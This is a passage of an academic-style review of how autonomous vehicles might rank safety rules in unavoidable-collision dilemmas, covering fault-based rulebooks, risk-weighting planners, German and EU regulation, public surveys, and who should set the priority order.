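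D'Amato and colleagues get shakier support from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review of a book on these dilemmas, recounts that in the 1985 paper they cite, Thomson accepted that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. She ruled out pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Swerving a car seems more like diverting the trolley than pushing the man, so the paper gives little support to a ban on swerving. Thomson changed her mind about the bystander in 2008, and her later view would support D'Amato and colleagues better.

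The ban also leaves some cases open. Two pedestrians might step out together when the lane has room to miss either one but not both. Both are part of the hazard, so the ban allows hitting either. The vehicle must soften the collision as much as it can, but if the impacts would be equally hard, the principles don't determine which pedestrian to spare.

### Putting fault first

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), working at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, introduced the rulebook in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They arrive at the same manoeuvre for a different reason. One of their example rulebooks ranks avoiding collisions for which the vehicle would be at fault above avoiding collisions that somebody else causes. The delivery vehicle would be at fault if it hit a car in the oncoming lane, but probably not if it hit a pedestrian who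 had just stepped out, so it brakes and stays in its lane.

One objection is that this puts the company's liability before people's injuries. An experiment with the planner of nuTonomy's research car provides a rough test. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. The one in the car's own lane was driving against traffic. Censi and colleagues limited braking to 3.5 m/s², which made a collision unavoidable, and scored each collision by the car's speed on impact.

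When the planner treated all collisions alike, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving left more distance for braking. When it ranked at-fault collisions as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle, which made the impact harder. From the figures given, the car would hit the wrong-way vehicle at about 15 km/h, compared with about 12 km/h for the other vehicle if swerving had added a metre to the gap.

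A difference of 3 km/h is small, but strict priority sets no limit on how large the difference can be. The same two rules would make the car hit a wrong-way driver at 50 km/h to avoid scraping a lawful driver at walking pace.

Fault has some moral weight, because the driver in the opposite lane relies on others to keep to their side, and traffic would hardly work if nobody could rely on that. But this doesn't justify letting fault outweigh any injury, however severe. Ranking collisions by fault can also leave an innocent person unprotected. If the delivery vehicle had been speeding when the pedestrian stepped out, a court might hold it at fault for both possible collisions. Both would then come under the higher rule, and the planner would choose the slower impact, which could mean swerving into the oncoming car. The innocent driver would lose protection because the delivery vehicle had broken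 the law, but would keep it under the duty-of-care principle.

A designer could rank harm above fault. Censi and colleagues also suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. If that rule had strict priority, fault would affect the choice only when two trajectories transferred exactly the same energy, which almost never happens. To give fault more influence, the designer would have to treat similar injuries as equal.

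The dilemma in the experiment also depends on the braking limit. At 8 m/s², the figure used for a dry road in the earlier examples, the car would stop in less than six metres and hit nobody.

### Spreading the risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) do compare the two risks in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their planner samples many trajectories and calculates the risk each one creates for every road user. A neural network predicts the other road users' most likely paths, with a spread of probabilities around them, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate the chance of a collision. Each road user's risk is the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment of the trajectory.

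The harm figure approximates the chance of a serious injury. The researchers calculated it with equations fitted to American crash records, using separate equations for people in vehicles and for people on foot or on bicycles. The figure depends largely on how much a collision changes a person's speed. If a 1,500 kg vehicle hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 24 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 23 km/h and the vehicle's by about 1 km/h. The researchers left out property damage, and they deliberately did not decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

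The planner then combines four principles into one cost:

risk cost = b·B + e·E + m·M − b·R

The small letters are weights that the designer sets, and the capitals stand for the following quantities:

- B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk across all road users. Minimising it minimises the total.
- E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
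- M, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. The designer can raise it to a power of one or more to reduce its influence, because it ignores low probabilities.
- R, the responsibility principle, takes each person's risk and multiplies it by a score for how far they are responsible for it, from 0 up to just under 1. Subtracting it makes the planner care less about the risk to people who created the danger.

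For the delivery vehicle, with no responsibility assigned and M left at a power of one, the costs are:

| Manoeuvre | B | E | M | Cost with all weights at 1 | Cost with M at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Swerve | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the vehicle brakes because swerving could cause a head-on crash, the worst possible outcome for any one person. Halving the weight on M makes it swerve. If the pedestrian then gets a responsibility score of 0.6 for stepping out illegally, the penalty for braking falls by 0.06 to 0.34, and the vehicle brakes again. A designer chooses these numbers, so anyone who finds one of the settings unfair is disagreeing with the designer's choice.

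That last step uses an average for R, where the preprint uses a plain sum. With two people and a score above 0.5, subtracting the sum would outweigh the responsible person's share of B, so those two terms together would reward the planner for increasing that person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say the formula never does this without some benefit, so they presumably meant an average. The preprint also prints B instead of R in the last term, but the explanation makes clear that R was intended.

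The equality principle can favour making one person worse off without helping anyone, a problem philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one trajectory leaves one person at a risk of 0.1 and another at zero, while a second puts both at 0.1, with the same worst possible harm. With equal weights, B and E add up to 0.15 for the first trajectory and 0.10 for the second, so the planner would choose the second. With two road users, the designer can prevent this by keeping the weight on E below half the weight on B.

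A fifth principle limits the trade-offs by setting a maximum acceptable risk. The planner sorts trajectories into four levels of validity and always chooses from the highest level available. A trajectory that exceeds the maximum risk is excluded from the top level. For example, the planner would stay behind a cyclist if overtaking exceeded that maximum. Within each level, the planner compares trajectories using a weighted sum. For valid trajectories, the sum includes risk, discomfort and delay, so the planner may accept a small extra risk to make progress. If no trajectory is valid, it considers only risk.

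Geisslinger and colleagues examined the principles in 2,000 scenarios. They argue that manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour their own passengers, and report that distributing risk in those passengers' favour leaves weaker road users worse off. The scenarios can be used to compare how different priorities affect people's risks, but not to determine which weights are right.

### Answering the strongest claim

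*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, everyone on the road has a claim on how the vehicle treats them, and a worse potential injury makes the claim stronger. In a dilemma, the vehicle responds to the strongest claim. Each person also has a valence, a weight that depends on who they are or on their relation to the vehicle, such as being its passenger.

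The theory also accounts for uncertainty. If a claim's strength is the injury multiplied by its probability, the pedestrian's claim is 0.2 and the driver's is 0.1. The delivery vehicle would swerve if their valences were equal, but brake if the driver's valence were more than twice the pedestrian's.

Evans and colleagues do not add claims together, because they follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that moral reasons must concern single individuals. Suppose the oncoming car has five occupants, each facing a risk of 0.1. Their total risk is 0.5, more than twice the pedestrian's, but surprisingly the vehicle still swerves, because no single occupant has as strong a claim as the pedestrian. Elsewhere Evans and colleagues write that the vehicle should satisfy as many claims as possible, which is hard to reconcile with their refusal to add claims together.

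One argument for some partiality towards passengers is that people expect it. A passenger may see the car as acting on her behalf, and people might refuse to use a car that gave their safety no special weight. On this view, being a passenger is still only one factor, and injuries to others also count.

The theory is meant to accommodate different moral views and to evaluate whether the public would accept a vehicle's decisions. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version that has the same purpose and combines valences with several possible decision rules. This makes the theory useful for comparing policies, but it does not establish which valences a designer should use, and a prejudiced society could build its prejudices into the vehicle's decisions. Evans and colleagues recognise this danger and expect ethical principles and legal rules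 to limit which features may count.

### What a vehicle may not weigh

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister issued rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Under Rule 8, there is no standard answer to a choice between one human life and another. Rule 9 bans any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another and prohibits the parties who generate mobility risks from sacrificing uninvolved people.

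Under Rule 9, however, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's members could not agree on how this fits with the ban on offsetting. They came closest to accepting a count of victims when several people are already in imminent danger, as with the two pedestrians who step out together. They firmly refused to let a vehicle sacrifice someone who was safe, so on that reading the delivery vehicle has to brake.

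The commission's rules are not law, and the German Act of 2021 adopted only some of them. Section 1e(2) requires an accident-avoidance system that "does not factor in personal characteristics" (Kriebitz and colleagues' translation) when it cannot avoid a risk to one human life or another. The section does not generally ban offsetting victims or require the system to save the greater number. Kriebitz and colleagues think the legislators probably followed the commission and the constitutional court in rejecting such calculations, but they want the law to settle the matter because they think companies should not have to.

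They also point out that the Act does not define "personal characteristic", so it is unclear whether a vehicle may treat a jaywalker differently from somebody who obeys the law. Obeying a rule at a given moment is an action, unlike age or gender. Geisslinger and colleagues could keep their responsibility score in Germany if the courts accepted this distinction. Otherwise, the delivery vehicle could not use the 0.6 that made it brake.

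The European Union followed in August 2022 with Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. Annex II bans "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a risk to human life is unavoidable. The vehicle also may not put its occupants' lives above those of people outside it. Germany adopted a similar rule about occupants in a decree of June 2022, after a Mercedes representative announced that the company's cars would put their occupants first. Both texts seem to exclude the partiality that Evans and colleagues defend, at least where it would decide whose life is put at risk.

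The same annex requires the vehicle to take road users' vulnerability into account. It can therefore predict worse injuries for a pedestrian than for someone in a car, as the separate harm equations do. But an 80-year-old is also more vulnerable than a 30-year-old, and allowing for that would mean weighing people by age, so the vehicle has to use a less accurate injury forecast than it might one day be able to make. Most people would probably accept this, since the alternative is a vehicle that steers towards young people because they heal better. Lin's helmet example is harder because a helmet is equipment and not obviously a personal characteristic.

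Neither the regulation nor the Act states whether a vehicle should consider how many people each option would harm. The regulation requires the vehicle to minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. A manufacturer could read this as permission to hit one person to save five, or only as an instruction to drive carefully.

### Strict rights against totals

The choice between the methods depends on how large the risk to the other driver is and how many people share it. The next table keeps the pedestrian's risk at 0.2 and the harm to each person in the oncoming car at 0.4. It assumes that valences are equal and that the swerve would bring the oncoming car inside the duty-of-care envelope in every case.

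| Method | 25% chance of hitting one driver | 25% chance of hitting a car with five people | 2% chance of hitting one driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to each person | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| At-fault collisions first | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Lowest total risk | Swerve | Brake | Swerve |
| Weighted principles | Depends on the weights | Brake | Swerve |
| Strongest single claim | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

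If the harm figure is the chance of a serious injury, then in 1,000 emergencies of the first kind, braking would seriously injure about 200 pedestrians and swerving would seriously injure about 100 drivers. This is a powerful argument for adding up harms, because someone who did not know whether they would be the pedestrian or the driver would choose the policy that injures 100. The German commission considered a version of this argument, that a program which lowers everyone's risk equally is also in the interest of those it later harms, but declined to draw the conclusion.

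The argument works only if people share the risks and benefits. A driver who never steps out in front of traffic would carry an extra risk for the benefit of people who do. Adding up harms also ignores the driver's complaint that the vehicle directed a danger at someone who was not already threatened by it. Supporters of strict rights can accept that 100 is fewer than 200, but they deny that the difference gives anyone permission to use the driver's lane.

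A more practical objection is that the figures may be wrong. Swerving has the lower total only while the chance of a head-on collision stays below 50%, which depends on whether a startled driver brakes, freezes or swerves the same way. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's 2025 book recommends protecting the larger group, partly on the basis of survey evidence that Hölzer thinks they misread. In his reply, Hölzer uses this kind of uncertainty to argue that braking should be the default. Other road users may react unpredictably to a swerve, and a vehicle that leaves the road may roll over or hit an obstacle. Sensors cannot always count the people in the way, especially when some are hidden behind others.

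Hölzer finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers lane-keeping systems that drive by themselves but can ask a person to take over. It allows an evasive manoeuvre on three conditions:

1. The manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking, for the occupants and for other road users.
2. It does not cause a collision with another road user in the vehicle's predicted path.
3. It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

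The first condition compares risks. The second protects the oncoming driver, so the regulation rules out a swerve that would cause a new crash, even if that crash would do less harm than braking. The regulation does not specify how small the chance of a crash must be for the second condition to hold.

Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and in his own name. Braking by default is convenient for manufacturers because it is easier to defend in court. His argument is still good for present vehicles, but it too quickly infers lower risk from lower uncertainty. In the example, braking is the more certain option because it is certain to hit the pedestrian, which is not a reason to prefer it. The argument also weakens as predictions improve, whereas an argument from rights would not.

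Strict rights look least convincing in the last column of the table, where the chance of a collision with the oncoming car is 2%. The oncoming driver's risk is then 0.008, and the pedestrian's is 25 times as high. Every car that passes another on a two-lane road imposes some risk on it, so nobody can have a duty to impose no risk on other drivers. The duty is to take reasonable care, and imposing a risk of 0.008 for two seconds to spare the pedestrian a certain collision is hard to call unreasonable.

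A limit on the risk to any uninvolved person would keep most of the protection. With a limit of 0.01, the vehicle would brake in the first two columns and swerve in the third. The maximum acceptable risk that Geisslinger and colleagues propose, if set at 0.01, would give the same result in the third column, because only the swerve would be valid. In the first two columns it would protect nobody, because both manoeuvres exceed the limit and the planner falls back on the weighted sum. The limit would therefore have to apply in emergencies too. D'Amato and colleagues could adopt such a limit by shrinking the duty-of-care envelope when a life is at stake, but they would have to give up the claim that their vehicle never trades one person's safety for another's.

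## Deciding who sets the order

The choice of numbers such as the 0.01 limit on an uninvolved driver's risk can determine who gets hurt. Manufacturers make this choice by default, but legislators, expert committees, vehicle owners and the general public could each claim the right to make it.

### What gives each candidate authority

Legislators have the strongest formal claim to set the order, because voters can remove them and a statute binds every manufacturer equally. But they usually write in general terms, as in the German ban on using personal characteristics and the British test of an "acceptably low risk". Somebody else has to supply the exact definitions and figures that a vehicle's planning software needs.

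An expert committee can go into more detail and give its reasons, as Germany's ethics commission did in 2017. Yet the commission's members could not agree on whether a vehicle may base a decision on the number of victims. Expertise helps to determine how much room a car needs to react if a cyclist wobbles, but it helps much less in deciding how long other drivers should have to wait for the cyclist's sake. The committee is also not elected to make that decision.

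Manufacturers know best what their sensors can detect and how their vehicles brake. However, their customers sit inside the vehicle, so manufacturers have a reason to favour passengers over people outside, as Mercedes once announced it would. Manufacturers also compete, so a company whose vehicles left pedestrians more room could lose passengers to a faster rival.

Owners can reasonably claim a say over comfort, fuel and risks to themselves, but not over risks to people outside the vehicle. Passengers in a driverless taxi have a weak claim even to that limited say, because they don't own the vehicle and may spend only ten minutes in it.

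Everyone who walks, cycles or drives near these vehicles shares the risk, and most of them never agreed to it, so the public has a good claim to a say in the order too. But the public cannot set the order by voting on it, because even 14 rules make 91 pairs, and few voters would want to rank them all. Researchers have instead asked people about general values or particular cases, and the answers depend a good deal on how they ask.

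### A survey and two workshops in Britain

Before a government could write an ethical goal function, it would need to find out what people want. In *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of doing this, using a driverless city shuttle bus as their example.

In November 2022, Reed and colleagues opened an online survey and recruited most respondents through Facebook. Respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The study's funder, the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, reports more than 2,000 participants in its summary, *Self-driving but guided by people*. The researchers removed poor-quality responses and analysed the remaining 1,502.

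| What the bus should do | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 mph | 7.68 |
| Break the rules to avoid a collision, for example by crossing double white lines to miss a pedestrian who has stepped into the road | 7.32 |
| Take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if this risks injuring passengers | 6.96 |
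| Put its passengers first when it can't avoid hitting another vehicle | 5.23 |
| Take more risks to catch up after a traffic jam | 3.39 |

About 41% agreed completely with the first statement and 31% with the second. These answers fit the four conditions of D'Amato and colleagues quite well, since those conditions justify crossing the line to avoid a collision but not to avoid a delay.

The workshops seemed to contradict the survey. Fifteen people met in London in two groups, for about three hours each, to discuss several scenarios and then rank eight values. Legality, which meant that vehicles "must obey the rules of the road at all times", came third with an average rank of 3.27, behind the safety of other road users (2.93) and trust (3.00). One participant called the rules "sacred almost because they ensure safety". Reed and colleagues concluded that the participants thought obeying traffic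 rules was essential, and they describe the contrast with the survey as an "intriguing inconsistency".

Much of the apparent inconsistency comes from differences in the questions. In the workshop scenario about taking risks, a bus on its way to a theatre edges into oncoming traffic to stay on time. None of the scenarios involved breaking a traffic rule to avoid hitting somebody. Both groups did consider delay, and they agreed that the bus should follow the rules even if that made it late.

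People also answer differently when they rank a general value than when they judge a case. One workshop participant said that vehicles should not break the law, then immediately thought of a traffic light stuck on red. Three of the fifteen participants ranked legality first and one ranked it last, so the group was less united than the summary suggests. In the survey, Reed and colleagues scored the importance of legality by adding up answers to related statements. The score was low partly because respondents favoured breaking a rule to avoid a collision, an answer that lowered it even if the respondent wanted the bus to obey the law in every other situation.

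The disagreement about ambulances is harder to dismiss. Survey respondents tended to favour breaking a rule to let an ambulance pass, for example by driving through a red light. The second workshop discussed much the same manoeuvre, and most of its seven participants wanted the bus to obey the law. The survey statement mentioned the benefit to the ambulance but no danger to anyone else. The workshop participants had time to think about danger, and one said the answer depended on how the risk to the people in the ambulance compared with the risk to those on the bus. That may explain the difference, but it could also be due to chance because the group was so small.

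Neither sample represents Britain. The survey reached mainly Facebook users willing to spend 11 minutes on it for a chance to win a voucher, and some workshop participants came from the same survey. Reed and colleagues recommend next showing people simulated scenes and adjusting them based on the answers. For example, if one person thinks a gap in traffic is big enough for the bus, the next person would see a smaller gap.

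The study also has some evidence on whom people would trust to decide. Respondents rated their trust in technology companies to produce safe self-driving buses, and the average was 6.65 among those aged 18 to 24 but 4.12 among those aged 55 to 64. In the workshops, several people brought up Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. One participant wanted a legal framework "set by society and not by the manufacturers". Another asked what would happen if the government was corrupt.

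Respondents were divided on whether the bus should put its passengers first, which gives little support to the "ethical knob", a control that would let owners choose an altruistic, impartial or egoistic setting. The lawyers Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed the knob and suggested different insurance arrangements for each setting. Higher premiums would make selfish owners pay for their choice, but rich owners could more easily afford priority over pedestrians.

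### Comparing ranked rules with drivers' judgements

Researchers at the self-driving car company Motional had already used simulated scenes to test a set of ranked rules. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) showed people two videos of a vehicle handling the same situation differently and asked which showed more reasonable driving. The 65 participants came from Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and each had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. They compared 1,682 pairs drawn from 92 traffic situations. Several people judged each pair, for a total of 40,560 judgements.

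Separately, experts at the company wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing any of these judgements. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users came first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the road. Rules about safe distance, speed and lanes came lower. The researchers then checked how often the crowd's choice of video matched the rulebook's ranking.

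The rulebook agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. It could not rank another 118, mostly because the experts had deliberately left the order of two rules open. The typical participant agreed with the crowd's verdict 84.1% of the time, though that figure is slightly inflated because participants' own votes helped to form the verdict. A version of the rulebook that used a simple learned model to fill the gaps agreed with the crowd on 57% of the pairs that divided people most evenly and 87% of those where people were nearly unanimous.

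A model that learned from the crowd's choices did slightly better overall, at 82.3%. But in one pair, where the vehicle hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle, the model ranked hitting the pedestrian as the better outcome. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as better, as did 29 of the 34 people who judged the pair. A model can make this error and still have a higher average because most pairs contain no collision. This is a good reason to have experts or legislators set the top of the order rather than infer it from popular choices.

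The crowd's choices exposed a weakness in how the rulebook orders its lower-ranked rules. In one pair of videos, the vehicle either passes very close to a vehicle on its right or moves slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook favoured the close pass because the rule about staying on the correct side ranked higher. All 14 people who judged the pair chose the other video, much like crossing the line to give the parked van more room. Helou and colleagues suggest that a less strict order could ignore small breaches of a higher rule, with the threshold learned from data.

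The test covered only easy conditions: sunny weather, two simple maps, and no cyclists, traffic lights or stop signs. Other road users did not react to the vehicle. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, and speed and comfort are hard to judge on a screen. The crowd were all experienced drivers, whose idea of a reasonable gap may differ from that of someone who only walks. Agreement with this crowd is therefore evidence that other drivers would find the vehicle's behaviour normal, but not that the behaviour is fair to everybody.

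### When popular preferences are prejudices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study of public opinion on these questions. Visitors to a website chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three passengers. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. In choices involving age, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Participants had weaker preferences for saving women, fit people and people of higher status.

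The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Even if they did, a preference for saving executives over homeless people would be a poor reason to program cars to do so. Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences need not be the main authority for policy, but argue that policymakers should know about them, because a government that refuses to favour children will have to explain that choice when a vehicle kills a child.

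The method may also create some of the preferences it measures, because visitors could not choose to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. In a second group, which had the additional option of treating men and women equally, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

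Awad and colleagues replied that the result may depend on how the equal option is worded, according to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*. "Treat equally" does sound more attractive than any option that mentions killing. But Bigman and Gray had run another study where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it, including 92.6% when the choice was about gender. The exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% preferred to save people who were following the rules. Many people therefore seem to see jaywalking as different from age or gender, the distinction that German law leaves unclear.

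### Learning the order from human feedback

A developer could also let the software learn its priorities from people's choices instead of writing down an order. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* (preprint, August 2026), using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of actions, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. The decision-making program then learns to choose actions that the reward model scores highly.

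The researchers wrote 200 emergency scenarios in which braking is not enough and the vehicle must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Under their utilitarian rule, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. Two people recruited from a college population, neither trained in ethical theory, provided feedback. The program that learned from this feedback chose the correct action in 42.5% of the test cases. When the researchers removed the feedback and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

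Mbrice and colleagues report that the model favoured self-sacrifice in about half of the scenarios. They conclude that it learned this preference from the two raters, who rewarded self-sacrifice over reducing casualties.

A training fault might also explain their results. The program never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although left was the correct choice in exactly half of them. A preference for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain why a program would avoid swerving left but not right, and the researchers themselves describe the reward model as overfitting to noise in the feedback. Also, the utilitarian rule counted only pedestrians, so a swerve that saved pedestrians at the passengers' expense would have counted as correct.

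Removing the feedback also removed the reward model, so the comparison cannot show whether the raters' values or a fault in the model kept the program from swerving left. A better test would be to train the reward model on artificial feedback that follows the utilitarian rule. If the program still did not swerve left, the raters' values would not be the cause.

Each scenario in the experiment was a list of 40 numbers, such as the vehicle's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction, and the program made a single choice. No driving was simulated. The experiment is a useful warning that a program trained on human feedback can depart from the rule its designers intended. But it is weak evidence of how a vehicle would behave on a road, and two raters are too few to show what people in general prefer.

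Another problem with learning priorities this way, even from a large and careful group of raters, is that nobody can read the resulting order in the weights of a reward model. People would learn the order mostly by watching what the vehicles did, whereas a legislator can read a written order and object to it.

### Dividing the decision

The work of setting the order can be divided fairly well among four groups, though none can do all of it. Legislators can fix the few priorities that matter most, such as putting people above property, and ban the use of personal features. A regulator with expert advice can set distances and risk limits and publish the reasons. Manufacturers can propose settings and supply test results, as long as someone else approves the settings. Owners can choose among options that are equally safe for other people.

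The public would judge specific cases before the regulator decides. If nearly everyone rejects what the order requires, as with the close pass in the Motional videos, the regulator should have to change the order or explain why it won't. This gives the public influence without letting a majority remove protections from people it dislikes.

Regulators may still depend on manufacturers for most of their information. One remedy is a rule that operators must share a bus's data with government investigators after a crash. Reed and colleagues' respondents strongly supported this, giving it an average of 8.94 out of 10.

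### Different orders in different places

Epting proposes letting the ranking vary from place to place, and Glavaničová and Pascucci adopt the idea. It is most convincing where places contain different things. A vehicle that cannot avoid hitting either a parked car or a medieval fountain could reasonably hit the car, and one beside a nature reserve might slow down more for animals. Neither rule reduces anyone's protection from injury.

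Differences in what people prefer are a weaker reason to vary the order between countries. Awad and colleagues found three broad groups of countries, Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. France belongs to the Southern group and many other European countries to the Western one, but the European Union's approval rules ban weighting by personal characteristics in all member states, regardless of local preferences.

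Jaywalking is a harder case. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that people elsewhere are more tolerant because they are used to seeing others break rules without punishment. A country could use such findings to set the responsibility score in Geisslinger and colleagues' formula. But in a town with few crossings, pedestrians may have no practical way to cross legally, and a high score would penalise them for the town's poor planning.

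Driving style also varies by place. One workshop participant in Reed and colleagues' study expected a bus to take more risks in London than in the countryside, because London drivers are more aggressive. Some local adjustment makes sense, since a vehicle that never edges forward in heavy traffic may never get out of a junction. The adjustment should affect how firmly the vehicle claims a gap, but it should not change how much danger the vehicle may impose on a pedestrian.

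Local orders also cause practical problems. Pedestrians cannot see which order a vehicle is following, unlike drivers, who can read a town's speed limit on a sign. Developers would also have to test every version. If ten cities each chose how far vehicles must stay from cyclists, a manufacturer would need to check in each city that the required distance did not rule out a swerve that could save somebody else. A national order for risks to people, with local settings for property, wildlife and driving style, would avoid most of these problems.

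### Revising the order

Whoever sets the order will get some of it wrong. Disagreements between the rules and the public can help to find the mistakes, but reordering the rules is not always the right correction. Helou and colleagues found cases that called for three other changes:

- **Change a distance.** In one pair, the vehicle changed lanes to stay farther from a pedestrian who was off the road. None of the 14 people who judged the pair preferred this, which suggests that the required distance was too large.
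- **Change how a rule measures danger.** In another pair, 33 of 34 people preferred a slower vehicle, although the rulebook treated it as the worse breach of the distance from a pedestrian on the road. The rule probably gave too little weight to speed.
- **Add a rule.** A third pair involved pedestrians on a crossing, and the rulebook had no rule about giving way to them there.

Experts still have to check whether the crowd is right. A large safety margin looks excessive in a short video where the pedestrian stays on the pavement, but on a real street it is there to protect the one pedestrian in several thousand who may step out.

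Crashes will also create pressure to change the order, particularly if a child dies. A regulator that rewrites the order after a single crash may move the danger to people whose injuries attract less attention. Before approving a change, it should test the new order on the cases that justified the old one and publish how the risk to each group of road users changes. These checks matter more for software than for human drivers because an update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet overnight, while drivers adapt to a new rule gradually. The regulator could require a trial in a few vehicles first, and should keep a dated copy of every version so that investigators know which order a vehicle was following when it crashed.

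## Writing the rules as measurements and putting them in order

A dated copy of the order is useful to an investigator only if it is precise enough for software to follow. Censi and colleagues' rulebook, which can be used to rank collisions by fault, achieves this precision by using a number to show how badly a trajectory breaks each rule and by putting the rules in a priority order. The order may leave some rules unranked against each other.

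### Rules as violation measures

A traffic code sets out what drivers must do, but it rarely covers how a driver who cannot comply should limit the breach. To address this gap, Censi and colleagues define a rule as a function that takes everything that happens in a scene, including other road users' movements, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse breaches. No outcome is forbidden, because a vehicle with only terrible options must still choose the least terrible one.

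They use a speed limit of 45 km/h to show why the choice of measure matters. The simplest measure is 0 if the vehicle always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. If a vehicle had to exceed the limit for one second, slowing down again would not improve its score. A better measure counts the seconds above the limit, but it treats 50 km/h and 90 km/h alike. Their third measure multiplies those seconds by the highest excess speed. Four seconds with a top speed of 50 km/h then scores 4 × 5 = 20, and two seconds with a top speed of 65 km/h scores 2 × 20 = 40. A planner that counted only seconds would choose the two-second breach, while one that used the product would choose the four-second breach.

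One measure for collisions with people is the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This energy depends on the square of the speed, so a vehicle that cannot avoid a crash still improves its score a good deal by braking.

Under this measure, hitting a lighter person counts as less serious. If a 1,500 kg vehicle hits a pedestrian at 24 km/h and both then move at the same speed, a 75 kg adult gains about 1,500 joules and a 25 kg child about 540. Read literally, the rule makes hitting the child about a third as bad. It would also let body weight influence whom the vehicle hits, which the European Union's ban on weighting by personal characteristics seems to forbid. Assuming the same body weight for everybody would solve the problem, as would using the vehicle's speed on impact, as Censi and colleagues did in their collision experiment.

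*ScenicRules* is a benchmark with measures for 19 rules. For the rule about staying on the road, it adds the area of the vehicle's outline that is off the road to the square of the distance from the road. Area alone would give the same score to a car ten metres into a field and one just past the verge, because it stops growing once the whole vehicle has left the road.

A trajectory lasts several seconds and can pass many people, so the designer also has to combine many measurements into one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) does this in three steps. It scores the breach at each moment for each road user, combines the scores over time, and then combines the results across road users. At each step the designer can take the largest value, add the values up or use another formula.

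Suppose a vehicle should stay one metre from other vehicles. One trajectory passes a single car at 40 cm, a shortfall of 60 cm, and another passes three cars at 70 cm, a shortfall of 30 cm each. The second trajectory is better if we compare the largest shortfalls (30 cm against 60 cm), but the first is better if we compare the sums (60 cm against 90 cm). *ScenicRules* uses the largest shortfall by default and offers the sum as an alternative. If the rule protects cyclists instead of parked cars, this choice determines whether one person bears a large danger or several people bear a smaller one. A programmer could make that choice without noticing that it is an ethical one, on which Evans and colleagues disagree with people who add up harms.

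### An order with gaps

In a rulebook, one rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or the designer can leave two rules unranked against each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each. Avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable part of the road and respecting the lane direction can have equal rank. Property safety and animal safety can stay unranked.

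The planner uses the ranking of rules to rank trajectories. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more severely than the other does, the other violates some higher-ranked rule more severely. If neither trajectory meets this condition, the rulebook does not rank them, and the developer may let the vehicle take either.

If every rule ranks either above or below every other rule, the comparison follows strict priority, which works like alphabetical order. The planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they are exactly equal on the first.

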